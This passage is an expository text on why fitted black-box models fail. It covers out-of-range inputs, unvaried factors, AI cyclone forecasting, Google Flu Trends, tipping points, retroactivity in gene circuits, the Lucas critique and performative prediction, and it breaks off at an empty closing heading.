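A black-box model can fail even if the mechanism it describes has not drifted or switched, because the data used to build it cover only the conditions that occurred during recording. Later, a known input can leave its recorded range, a factor that stayed constant can start to vary, or a process inside the system can cross a threshold.

### Leaving the recorded range

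An engineer who tried only inputs between 3 and 5 on the S-shaped response curve used earlier to find rest points, f(u) = 10u²/(16 + u²), would see the output rise from 3.60 to 6.10. A straight line through the endpoints is off by at most 0.16 within that range. For an input of 10, the line predicts 12.3, but the true output is 8.6 and stays below 10 for every input. More readings between 3 and 5 would show that the curve bends, but many curves that bend the same way there flatten at different levels.

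The engineer can at least see that 10 lies outside the record. With several inputs, conditions outside the record are harder to notice, because each input can stay within its own range while the combination is new. A record may include hot days and humid days but none that were both.

### A factor that never varied

Suppose sunshine also warms the heated room, along with a refrigerator that always runs:

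x[k+1] = 0.9x[k] + 0.5u[k] + cs[k] + e.

Here s is the strength of the sun, c is its effect and e is the heat from the refrigerator. If s = 1 throughout the record, the readings depend only on the sum c + e. An engineer can estimate that sum, say 0.2, as accurately as she likes. But c = 0.15 with e = 0.05 fits the record perfectly, and so does c = 0 with e = 0.2. When clouds cut s to zero, the room cools by 1.5 degrees in the first case and not at all in the second.

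The constant heater setting caused the same problem, but the engineer knew that the heater mattered, while she may never have thought of the sun. Her program will return a constant of 0.2 with a small margin of error, which allows for thermometer errors but not for a change in the weather.

To estimate c, she has to shade the window, wait for a cloudy day, or use records from a similar room that include cloudy days. The last option works only if sunshine affects both rooms in the same way.

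### Cyclones withheld from a weather model

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created such a gap in the training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. They trained versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to predict the weather from past weather, on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere.

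One version of the model was trained on all the data. Another was trained without any tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five classes. Others were trained without these storms from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. The test storms were category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

All versions of the model were about equally accurate for global weather. But according to the research group's website, envfluids, the model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. Average accuracy would not have revealed this, because intense cyclones make up a tiny part of the world's weather.

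The model did better when strong storms were missing from the record of one ocean but present in that of another. Sun and colleagues report that it showed promise in applying what it learned from storms in one region to forecasts elsewhere, probably because intense cyclones work in much the same way in both oceans. Pacific storms could therefore supply the variation that the Atlantic record lacked. A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examines the same idea for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024.

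Newer models forecast cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational AI models improved on a leading physics-based system, by a larger proportion near cyclones than globally. But after further training on a different set of analyses, their storm intensities were still distributed much as in ERA5. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. It predicted storm intensity better than specialised regional models, and its track forecasts had a lead-time advantage of more than a day over the best global models.

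These results show that some AI models can forecast extreme storms. They don't show whether such a model can extrapolate beyond its training data, because neither comparison withheld the strong storms from training. WeatherNext Cyclones is an example of addressing a missing range by finding data that cover it.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how many people were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. It was meant to predict the figure that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes from surveillance reports, usually about two weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) examines why its estimates went wrong.

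The developers of Google Flu Trends looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. Because flu and winter usually arrive together, a term could match the flu record merely by being seasonal. The developers removed some seasonal terms by hand, including searches about high school basketball. In 2009 an influenza pandemic arrived out of season, and the model missed it completely. Lazer and colleagues call the original version "part flu detector, part winter detector". Before the pandemic, the record had given little basis for separating flu from winter.

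Google's engineers updated the model that year. Starting in August 2011, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

The most common explanation was that people had changed how they searched. Alarming news coverage could lead healthy people to look up flu symptoms, so that the same amount of illness produced more searches. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but a panic in one season can't explain overestimates lasting more than two years. They also point out that the 2009 version had held up during other flu panics.

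They think changes to the search service are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it now returned possible diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough". Someone who searched for flu might follow a suggestion to search for flu treatments. The service therefore affected how illness led to searches, but the model treated that relationship as fixed.

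The evidence for this is indirect. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. But Google never documented the model's 45 search terms, so Lazer and colleagues had to use correlated terms from a public tool that offered only national data. The distinction still matters for repairing the model, because Google could date its own changes and check the model after each one, but nobody keeps a comparable log of public alarm.

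The searches still contained useful information. In the period after fitting, Google Flu Trends had a mean absolute error of 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a projection from older CDC data and the time of year. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232. Lazer and colleagues add in *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities—Response*, a reply to other researchers later in 2014, that such problems are not inherent to big data.

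### A rest point that disappears

In the third kind of failure, every input can stay within its recorded range while something inside the system approaches a threshold. The feedback loop with the S-shaped curve can fail this way if the curve's upper limit, earlier fixed at 10, becomes a number m that can change:

f(u) = mu²/(16 + u²).

This limit might depend on a supply of nutrients that nobody measures. The loop can still rest at zero, and its other rest points are now

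u = (m ± √(m² − 64))/2.

As before, the larger one is stable and the smaller one is the threshold for collapse. At either point, 16 + u² equals mu, so the slope of the curve is 32/(mu). If the output settles before each trip around the loop, each trip multiplies a small disturbance by this slope.

| m | Threshold | Upper rest point | Slope at upper rest point | Trips for a disturbance to fade to a tenth |
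|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 9 | 2.44 | 6.56 | 0.54 | 4 |
| 8.5 | 2.81 | 5.69 | 0.66 | 6 |
| 8.1 | 3.42 | 4.68 | 0.84 | 14 |
| 8.01 | 3.80 | 4.21 | 0.95 | 45 |

As m falls, the rest point and the threshold approach each other. They meet at 4 when m is 8, and for any smaller m, zero is the only rest point. If m falls from 8.1 to 7.9, a change of 2.5%, the output takes 20 trips to fall from 4.68 to 3.39 and then only 13 more to fall below 0.01. Raising m back to 10 does not undo the collapse, because zero is stable for every m. Something would also have to push the output above 2.

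A model fitted at m = 10 would describe the loop very well near its rest point, where each trip shrinks a disturbance to 0.4 of its size, but no one could tell from that number that a threshold exists.

### Slower recovery as a warning

The last column of the table shows that the loop recovers more and more slowly as it nears the collapse, because the slope approaches 1. An observer who doesn't know the mechanism could therefore look for warning of a collapse by tracking how long the output takes to recover after a disturbance.

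The loop's random fluctuations can be used in place of a deliberate disturbance. Suppose each trip multiplies the deviation from rest by the slope φ and adds an independent random disturbance of variance σ². The fluctuations have variance σ²/(1 − φ²), and the correlation between one reading and the next is φ. As m falls from 10 to 8.1, the variance nearly triples, from 1.19σ² to 3.46σ², and the correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.84. Fluctuations that grow larger and more persistent in this way are early-warning signals.

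False alarms arise because systems can slow down without approaching a threshold. If the owner of the heated room improves its insulation so that it keeps 0.95 of its warmth at each step instead of 0.9, disturbances last longer and the variance of its temperature almost doubles. The room still has a single resting temperature, though, and is in no danger of collapse. Longer spells of warm and cold weather can also cause a false alarm, because they make the room's temperature more persistent even if the room is unchanged.

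Chance produces false alarms too. An estimate of φ from n readings has a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/n), or 0.09 for 100 readings when φ is 0.4. A loop that stays at m = 10 will therefore give an estimate of 0.54 or more in about one of every sixteen 100-reading windows. But 0.54 is also the true value at m = 9, when the loop is halfway to collapse. A higher alarm level prevents most false alarms but delays the real one. Longer windows give more precise estimates but mix old conditions with new ones, so a rapid decline in m can end in collapse before the estimate has risen much.

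Some collapses give no such warning. At m = 10, a single shock that pushes the output from 8 to below 2 causes a collapse, even though the loop was recovering from small disturbances as quickly as ever. This test would also have failed to detect the fire smouldering in the sealed cavity, because the fire did not affect the thermometer until the lining failed.

An experimenter who can nudge the system and time its recovery can distinguish slow recovery from a variable environment. The nudge has to be small because at m = 8.1 the threshold is only 1.27 below the rest point, and too large a nudge could cause the collapse that the test is meant to predict.

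### How regulation hides mechanisms

Good regulation can hide almost all of a system's decline. Suppose the room has the thermostat that keeps changing the heater's power until the temperature is exactly on target, with a target of 10 degrees and a heater limited to 6 kilowatts. While the room keeps 0.9 of its warmth per step, it needs 2 kilowatts. If the insulation slowly deteriorates, the room needs 4 kilowatts when it keeps 0.8 and 6 when it keeps 0.7, but the temperature still settles at 10 degrees. At 0.6 the heater is already at its limit, and the temperature falls to 7.5. Someone who recorded only the temperature would conclude that the insulation had no effect until the temperature dropped. A record of the heater's power would have shown the decline much earlier.

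Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, argue that this is typical of complex systems in both biology and engineering. They argue that most of the complexity in such systems exists to make them robust, and that a much simpler system could perform the same basic function under ideal conditions. The extra machinery therefore has little visible effect in normal operation and is "only revealed by pushing systems to their extremes".

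They use clothing to illustrate this. A paper garment can replace cloth in an ideal environment, so someone who watched people only in mild weather would see no reason to wear three layers. In a storm, the outer layer protects the wearer from wind and water, the middle layer keeps the wearer warm, and the inner layer makes the outfit comfortable.

Their simplest mathematical example is an amplifier with feedback. If the amplifier multiplies signals by A and the feedback multiplies the output by C before returning it to the input, the overall gain is

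G = A/(1 − AC).

With C = −0.1, reducing the amplifier's strength A from 1,000 to 100 lowers the overall gain by only 8%, from 9.90 to 9.09. Reducing A further to 10 lowers the gain to 5. Doyle and Csete conclude that nobody can tell from outside what is happening inside without knowing the architecture and probing it with perturbations.

They describe their broader claim, that robust systems need layered architectures, as more speculative. But the algebra of the amplifier is enough to show that stable behaviour is weak evidence of healthy parts. For the same reason, a record of normal operation contains little information about the conditions in which regulation will fail.

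### Orbits without the force law

More data and a larger network do not necessarily reveal a mechanism. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which lets us predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives the force that produces the ellipse, and it applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits would go beyond predicting positions and learn Newton's law.

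Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error). They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its force predictions at the other points were poor.

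They also trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. They found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

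This comparison is partly unfair to the network. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. A record of positions therefore contains very little of the information needed to calculate the force, while the comparison model received that information directly. This difference does not easily explain the poor force predictions along a single planet's path, where the masses never change.

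A second experiment, with the board game Othello, suggests what such networks learn instead. When Vafa and colleagues further trained a network to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Because two different boards can permit the same moves, a network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between them.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the network's design was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, which makes distances hard to calculate. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build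 up.

They also varied how many past positions the network could use. For a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network that receives only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, while one that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue it. Liu and colleagues tested whether they could recover the force and the dimensions of the ellipse from the networks' internal activity. With two positions, they recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse's dimensions with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the figures were roughly reversed.

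An ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian forces if its designers restrict its input. But the network that fitted Kepler's ellipses made more accurate forecasts, because using many positions averages out noise. Anyone who chose between the two by forecast error would have picked the ellipse network, which doesn't represent the forces.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in conditions unlike its training, but they compared accuracy on ordinary orbits. Their simulations also gave every sun the same gravitational strength, so the network learned how force varies with distance but not how it varies with the sun's mass. If a new sun were twice as heavy, the network could not adjust its forces, because the sun's mass cannot be inferred from two positions.

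### New signals in a familiar system

Black-box models can predict responses to inputs that were not in their training data. Milocco and Uller (2023), in *A data‐driven framework to model the organism–environment system*, simulated an organism as a pair of interacting genes in a tank of fluid. The input was the temperature of the incoming fluid. The tank's temperature affected the genes, and the activity of the second gene warmed the tank. Depending on the input, the system settled with either the first or the second gene highly active.

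In 100 simulations, the input temperature moved randomly up or down by 0.02 at regular intervals. The model compared the last three inputs and outputs with the whole record, found the three most similar episodes and averaged what had come next. It contained no information about genes or heat.

Milocco and Uller then tested the model on constant temperatures and single pulses of warmth, neither of which had occurred in training. It predicted the activity of both genes over time well, including that an early pulse would switch the system to high activity of the second gene but the same pulse applied later would not. They also used the model to bring that gene's activity to three chosen levels.

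This is good evidence that a black-box model can handle a threshold if the record includes data from both sides of it. The test signals were new sequences, but the equations and the variables that mattered stayed the same, and the random inputs had already taken the system through the relevant combinations of temperature and gene activity. Because the method averages three recorded outputs, it could not predict gene activity above the highest level in the record. Milocco and Uller note that nonlinear methods typically need a lot of data from the region where the system will operate, and they leave open how well their method would work on more complex organisms.

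### Learning the dynamics

Some researchers hope to go further and predict how a system will behave in a regime absent from the record. In *Position*, a conference paper, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue that time-series models should try to reconstruct the rules by which a system moves from state to state, instead of only matching patterns in its past outputs. A model that had learned those rules could be run under new conditions, including those beyond a tipping point.

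They distinguish two kinds of tipping. In N-tipping, noise pushes a system over the threshold between two existing stable patterns, like the shock that moved the loop from 8 to below 2. In B-tipping, a slow change in a parameter makes the current pattern disappear, as when m falls below 8. They demonstrated both using simulated neurons. For N-tipping, they trained a small recurrent network on data from both patterns. For B-tipping, they trained one only on data from before the transition, and it predicted the neuron's switch from bursts of activity to regular spiking.

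The second result is stronger evidence than Milocco and Uller's, because the later regime was absent from training. But the neuron's control parameter was slowly changing in the training data, so the data contained some information about the effect of that change. The network did not have to estimate the effect of a factor that had stayed constant.

Most of the paper's other comparisons test how well models continue a familiar series, which is a different ability from predicting an unfamiliar regime. On energy, weather, traffic and physiological data, models designed to reconstruct dynamics reproduced long-term behaviour better than conventional forecasting models, which tended to settle into a flat line or a repeating cycle. The reconstruction models were also better at short-term forecasts on some datasets.

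The feedback loop shows why the step is difficult. Suppose someone can measure m as well as the output, and records the upper rest point as m falls from 10 to 9 to 8.5. The true relation is m = u + 16/u, which has its lowest value at m = 8. The formula

m = 7.22 + 0.0536(u − 0.80)²

fits the three readings equally well, to two decimal places, but its lowest value is 7.22. At m = 7.9 it predicts that the loop will rest safely at 4.36, when in fact the output collapses to zero. More readings closer to the threshold would separate the two formulas, but waiting for them uses up the time in which a warning would help.

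Durstewitz and colleagues acknowledge that a good approximation of a system's rules is never guaranteed, and that predicting regime changes is intractable in its most general form. They consider several approaches promising, including training on related systems that have already tipped, building physical laws into the model, and assuming that slow parameters can be separated from fast behaviour.

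## When parts change because they are connected, controlled or predicted

Worn insulation or a falling supply of nutrients will make a black-box model inaccurate whether or not anyone is using it. Other failures come from using the model, which may have described the part correctly until then. This happens when an engineer measures a part and then connects it to another, a government fits an equation and then sets policy by it, or a forecaster publishes a number and people act on it.

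### What a load does to a part

Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag (2008), in *Modular cell biology*, give the example of a water tank whose output is the pressure at its outlet pipe. Connecting a second tank to the pipe changes that pressure, because the water in the second tank pushes back. They call this backward effect retroactivity. Biologists who hope to measure the parts of a cell one at a time and then assemble them need to know how large it is.

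The part they analyse is a gene that makes a protein X. The protein controls other genes by binding to sites on their DNA. On its own, the gene obeys

dX/dt = k(t) − δX.

Here dX/dt is the rate at which the concentration of free protein changes, k(t) is the rate of production, which serves as the input, and δ is the rate of decay. A second gene downstream gives the protein somewhere to bind. If p is the concentration of binding sites and C the concentration of occupied ones, the equations become

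dX/dt = k(t) − δX + k₁C − k₂(p − C)X
dC/dt = −k₁C + k₂(p − C)X,

where k₁ and k₂ are the rates of unbinding and binding. The last two terms of the first equation are the retroactivity. They are zero in any test of the gene alone.

Binding takes about a second, while production and decay take many minutes, so the number of occupied sites keeps pace with the free protein: C = pX/(h + X), where h is the concentration at which half the sites are occupied. When the free protein rises by one small unit, the occupied sites rise by

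L = ph/(h + X)²

units. The gene therefore has to make 1 + L units of protein to raise the free concentration by one, and

dX/dt = (k(t) − δX)/(1 + L).

The load slows the response by a factor of 1 + L but leaves the resting level at k/δ. A steady-state response curve measured in isolation would still be right, but timing predicted from measurements in isolation would be wrong.

Del Vecchio and colleagues simulated a gene whose production rises and falls once every 21 hours, with p = 100, h = 1 and a decay rate of 1% per minute. The free protein averages 1, and at that level L is 100/4, or 25, so the connected gene responds 26 times more slowly. In isolation, the protein swings between about 0.1 and 1.9 and peaks an hour and a half after production does. By the formula, the load shrinks the swing to between 0.92 and 1.08 and lengthens the delay to five hours. If a biologist had built this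 oscillator to time other processes, connecting it to them would almost eliminate its rhythm.

The same sites slow the gene by only 1% when the protein is abundant (X = 100). An experimenter who tested the connection only at a high concentration could therefore conclude that the load was negligible and be wrong by a factor of 26 at a low concentration.

Whether the part has changed also depends on what the observer counts as its output. The equations above assume that bound protein doesn't decay. *Simplified mechanistic models of gene regulation for analysis and design* points out that if bound and free protein decay at the same rate and there is no feedback, adding binding sites has no effect on the total of the two. In the example, however, the free protein then settles at about a hundredth of its former level, so its steady response curve fails too.

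Experiments confirm the effect. Jayanthi, Nilgiriwala and Del Vecchio (2013), in *Retroactivity Controls the Temporal Dynamics of Gene Transcription*, measured how a gene module in living cells responded to an inducer, a chemical that switches it on, with and without downstream parts attached. The load from these parts delayed the response when they added the inducer and sped it up when they removed the inducer. The simple formula cannot reproduce this because it predicts that a load slows both rises and falls. Someone who knew only that the module carried a load could have corrected the prediction in the wrong direction.

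In *A load driver device for engineering modularity in biological networks*, Mishra, Rivera-Ortiz and colleagues (2014) measured how load affected a genetic circuit they had built. The load lengthened the circuit's response time by 76% and cut its bandwidth, the range of input frequencies it could follow, by 25%.

### Insulation

Engineers deal with loads by placing a device between the two parts. The device must draw very little from the part upstream, and its own output must hardly change when something downstream draws on it. Electronic amplifiers achieve the second property with high gain and strong feedback. Let u be the input, y the output and s the disturbance from the load. If the amplifier multiplies by G and subtracts a fraction F of the output from its input,

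y = G(u − Fy) + s, so y = (Gu + s)/(1 + FG).

With G = 100 and F = 1, a disturbance of 1 moves the output by only 0.01. This kind of feedback hid the amplifier's decline in Doyle and Csete's example, and here it hides the load.

Del Vecchio and colleagues propose two ways to build such a device in a cell. One uses a gene that produces a protein very quickly and an enzyme that destroys the protein almost as fast. In their simulations, it worked well with gains of 1,000 and 100, less well with 10 and unacceptably with 1. They add that the two higher gains may be hard to reach in a living cell.

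The other design uses two enzymes, one that attaches phosphate groups to an abundant protein and one that removes them. Only the protein with phosphate attached binds to the sites downstream. These reactions can happen within about a second, so if a load made the device 26 times slower, it would still settle in half a minute, which makes no difference to a signal that changes over hours. Speed protects the device without reducing the load. When Del Vecchio and colleagues slowed the reactions in their simulation, the insulation failed, and the device also began to load the part upstream.

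Mishra and colleagues built their load driver on this principle, using fast transfers of phosphate to protect a slower genetic circuit. With the driver in place, the circuit recovered almost all of its original performance.

### Shared variables

Jan Willems, whose fundamental lemma shows how one record can contain all the others, objected to describing systems as parts that send signals to one another. In a 2007 article, whose opening is reprinted in *Jan C. Willems' behavioral systems theory* (2025), he asked, "Did we, system theorists, get the physics right?" He complained that classical theory assumes inputs, outputs and one-way arrows before anyone has looked at the physics. *Ports and Terminals* (Willems, 2010) describes two connected electrical terminals as sharing one potential and one current, with neither sending anything to the other.

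If a battery gives 10 volts when nothing is attached and has an internal resistance of 1 ohm, its voltage V and current I satisfy V = 10 − I. A resistor of R ohms satisfies V = RI. When they are connected, both equations hold for the same V and I, so V = 10R/(1 + R). The voltage is 9.9 volts with a 99-ohm resistor and 5 volts with a 1-ohm resistor.

In Willems's account, connecting the battery to the resistor does not change the battery, although an engineer who had tested it alone and recorded "output: 10 volts" would say that it did. The battery allows a certain set of voltage-current pairs, the resistor allows another, and the connected circuit can have only a pair that belongs to both. Nobody needs to decide whether the voltage drives the current or the reverse.

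On this view, the engineer's mistake was a lack of excitation, since the current stayed at zero throughout the test. Two readings at different currents would have given the line V = 10 − I, which is enough to predict the voltage for any resistor. Del Vecchio and colleagues propose a similar remedy but keep inputs and outputs. They add an input for what comes back from downstream and an output for the part's effect on the part upstream that supplies it.

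The one-way picture is still adequate in many cases. Del Vecchio and colleagues accept it for signal processing and much of electronics, because engineers designed those systems to pass signals in one direction. It also works when the load is small. A resistor of 99 ohms or more lowers the battery's voltage by no more than 1%, and a thermometer takes too little heat from a room to cool it noticeably. An engineer can also measure the part with its load attached and use the resulting model as long as that load stays the same.

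### Haavelmo's throttle

The battery's equation stays the same whatever anyone connects to it, but the people economists model may change their behaviour when they learn that a policy has changed.

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the general problem with a car in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Someone driving on a flat, dry road could establish a very accurate relation between the position of the throttle and the car's top speed, and use it to drive at a chosen speed on that road. But the relation would not explain how the engine works, and it could stop holding as soon as any working part changed.

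Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it stays the same when other parts of the system change. In a car, the laws of combustion are highly autonomous because they still hold on a hill or with a worn gearbox. The relation between throttle and speed has little autonomy because it depends on the road, the load and every part of the car. A good fit to data from a single flat road doesn't show how autonomous a relation is.

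### The Lucas critique

Suppose output, measured in percentage points above its normal level, follows

y = 0.5(p − e),

where p is inflation and e is the inflation that people expected. Firms produce more when prices rise faster than expected, because each of them takes part of the increase for higher demand for its own goods. Throughout the record, people expect inflation of 2%. An economist who doesn't observe expectations fits

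y = 0.5p − 1,

and it fits perfectly. The equation predicts that raising inflation from 2% to 6% will add 2 points of output. It will, for as long as people go on expecting 2%. Once they expect 6%, output is back to normal and inflation is still 6%. If the government then returns inflation to 2% before expectations fall, output drops 2 points below normal.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this is a general defect of using fitted economic models to compare policies. The equations summarise decisions by households and firms. Those decisions depend on what people expect, which depends on the policy in force. So a new policy changes the equations that economists wanted to use to evaluate it. Lucas says little in the argument is new, and credits Frank Knight, John Muth, Milton Friedman and Jacob Marschak with anticipating it.

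Lucas did not claim that the models forecast badly. Suppose inflation stays at 6% and expectations close half the remaining gap each year, so that output is 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points above normal in successive years. A forecaster who corrects the constant in the equation by last year's error misses by 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points. Her forecasts soon look excellent, but the corrections don't explain why the constant has to change. Her equation still has a slope of 0.5, so it still implies that another 4 points of inflation would permanently raise output by 2 points. Lucas describes this practice as normal among forecasters and thinks it sensible for forecasting.

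The slope can change as well. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own goods before they know the general price level. If general prices vary unpredictably with variance σ², and relative prices with variance τ², a seller attributes a share

τ²/(σ² + τ²)

of a surprising price rise to demand for the goods she sells. When the variances are equal, the share is one half. If sellers raise output one-for-one with what they take to be a relative price rise, this gives the 0.5 in the equation above. A policy that made the general price level four times as variable would reduce the share to 0.2. Sellers would have learned that a price rise usually means inflation, and the government would get less output from each surprise.

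Ignoring expectations can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Governments sometimes offer a temporary tax credit so that firms will invest sooner. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effect of such credits by treating every tax change as permanent. Lucas calculated that, with a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, a credit firms expect to be brief raises the capital they want about seven times as much as one they expect to last. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Both figures come from a model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected slower adjustment to lower the ratio somewhat.

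Lucas's remedy is to estimate how behaviour depends on the policy rule, instead of treating behaviour as fixed. This works only if the public understands the rule. When a government makes a series of unexplained decisions, outsiders cannot tell what people will expect, and Lucas thought that no model would ever forecast the results reliably. He concluded that policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond must explain their policy rules to them.

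### How much the relations changed

Lucas's evidence that estimated relations shift with policy was mostly indirect. He noted that forecasters kept refitting their wage and price equations and rarely checked them against data from before 1947. He also noted that equations relating inflation to unemployment had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but had missed the unfavourable shift that followed. Changing expectations would explain all of this, but so would other kinds of drift, including changes in technology, as Lucas acknowledged.

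His comparison of countries, published in 1973, gave more direct evidence. In the United States, where prices had been fairly stable, a rise in total spending went mainly into output within the year. In Argentina, where prices were volatile, it went almost entirely into prices. This fits his account of sellers who learn to discount price rises. In 1988, Laurence Ball, Gregory Mankiw and David Romer found that the effect on output was also weaker where average inflation was high, which they explained instead by firms changing their prices more often when inflation is fast. Under either explanation the slope depends on policy, so it lacks autonomy, but the two imply different slopes for a country with high and steady inflation.

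Other economists doubted that the problem was large in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons, in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), surveyed the literature citing Lucas and found almost no evidence that the critique applied to the relations studied. Glenn Rudebusch later examined why tests on American data often found no change in simple models that relate the economy to its own past, even though the Federal Reserve seemed to have changed how it set interest rates. He concluded that both findings could be right, because in plausible models with forward-looking behaviour, policy changes of the size that had occurred would alter those relations only slightly.

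Failing to detect a change is weak evidence of stability if the test often misses real changes. In 2001, Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which policy changes substantially altered the relations between variables, and a standard test often missed the change in samples of realistic length. Adding expectations to a model does not guarantee stability. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some forward-looking models were less stable across policy changes than backward-looking models that fitted better.

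Together, these studies give an economist some reason to trust a fitted relation for a policy change of a familiar size. They give much less reason to trust it for a change like the jump from 2% to 6% inflation, which is outside the record and would be noticed by the public.

### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

A forecaster can change behaviour without setting any policy. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting impossible. According to the review *Performative Prediction* (2023), he argued that any forecast published with enough authority would invalidate itself by causing economic activity that changed the outcome.

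Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that a forecaster could allow for people's reaction to a forecast. Suppose a forecast of a candidate's vote share affects the result. The result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so if it varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast must equal the result it causes. The argument fails if the reaction changes abruptly. If every driver avoids a road when the forecast exceeds 50% congestion and takes it otherwise, no forecast comes true.

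In 2020 Juan Perdomo and co-authors formulated the problem for machine learning and named it performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a two-step cycle. An organisation fits a model, and using the model then causes a distribution shift, which means the model now operates in conditions that differ from those that produced the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that the organisation usually refits the model to the new data, which restarts the cycle.

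Suppose an analyst forecasts that θ customers a day will close their accounts at a bank, and that the average number who do so is

10 + aθ.

The number a measures how strongly customers react to the forecast. Each month the analyst replaces the forecast with the latest average. If a is 0.5 and the first forecast is 0, the later forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20, where forecast and outcome agree. If a is 1.2, they are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing until the bank has no customers left. Refitting works like the feedback loop in the heated room, with a as the loop multiplier. Perdomo and co-authors proved that repeated refitting converges in general if the data respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how sharply the model's loss curves around its minimum. In this example, with squared error as the loss, the condition is that a is between −1 and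 1.

*Performative Prediction* says that some forecasts, such as traffic forecasts, can negate themselves. If an app forecasts a delay of θ minutes on a road and the average delay is then 10 − 1.2θ minutes, or zero if that is negative, an app that always repeats the latest delay alternates between forecasts of 10 minutes and zero, and is wrong every day. If it instead moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest delay each time, the forecasts are 0, 5, 4.5 and 4.55, and they settle at about 4.5. Smaller steps would not prevent the collapse of the bank with a = 1.2, because its steps are in the wrong direction and making them smaller only delays the collapse.

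An accurate forecast may also be harmful. With a = 0.5, the forecast of 20 is exactly right, but if the analyst had forecast 0, only 10 customers a day would have left. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always predict such events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. The proof uses a statistical standard called outcome indistinguishability, under which a chosen set of tests cannot distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. He also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. The first result answers Morgenstern's worry about accuracy, but the second means an organisation can't judge such a forecast by its errors alone.

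Small errors also don't show how strongly people react to a forecast. Once the bank's forecast has settled at 20, every month's record shows a forecast of 20 and about 20 closed accounts. The records would look the same if a were zero and 20 customers left for other reasons. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) therefore treats the use of a model as an intervention whose effect has to be estimated. This is difficult when the prediction follows exactly from a customer's recorded features, because the two always move together, like the weather and the heater under a perfect thermostat. The analyst could separate them by issuing forecasts of 18 and 22 in randomly chosen months. If an average of 19 accounts closed after the lower forecast and 21 after the higher one, a would be 0.5.

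Predictions can change what they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* cites stock-price models, which traders use to decide what to buy, and the property company Zillow, whose published estimates affect house sale prices. Stronger evidence comes from randomised tests. In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt gave volunteers a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results, and used tens of thousands of clicks to measure how much a search engine's ranking influences what people read. A search engine that learns from clicks therefore learns partly from its own earlier rankings.

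But a prediction's effect on people can be small, even if performative prediction occurs whenever a model makes predictions about people, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* holds. Wisconsin public schools used a model to identify pupils at risk of dropping out so that staff could help them. If that help had worked, some of the model's warnings should have turned out wrong. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) examined nearly a decade of data and found that the model ranked pupils accurately by risk. Its use may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the data could not rule out no effect. A fixed mapping from pupils' records to their risk may have been a reasonable approximation there because the warnings did little to change pupils' outcomes.

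### Whether adaptive systems resist control

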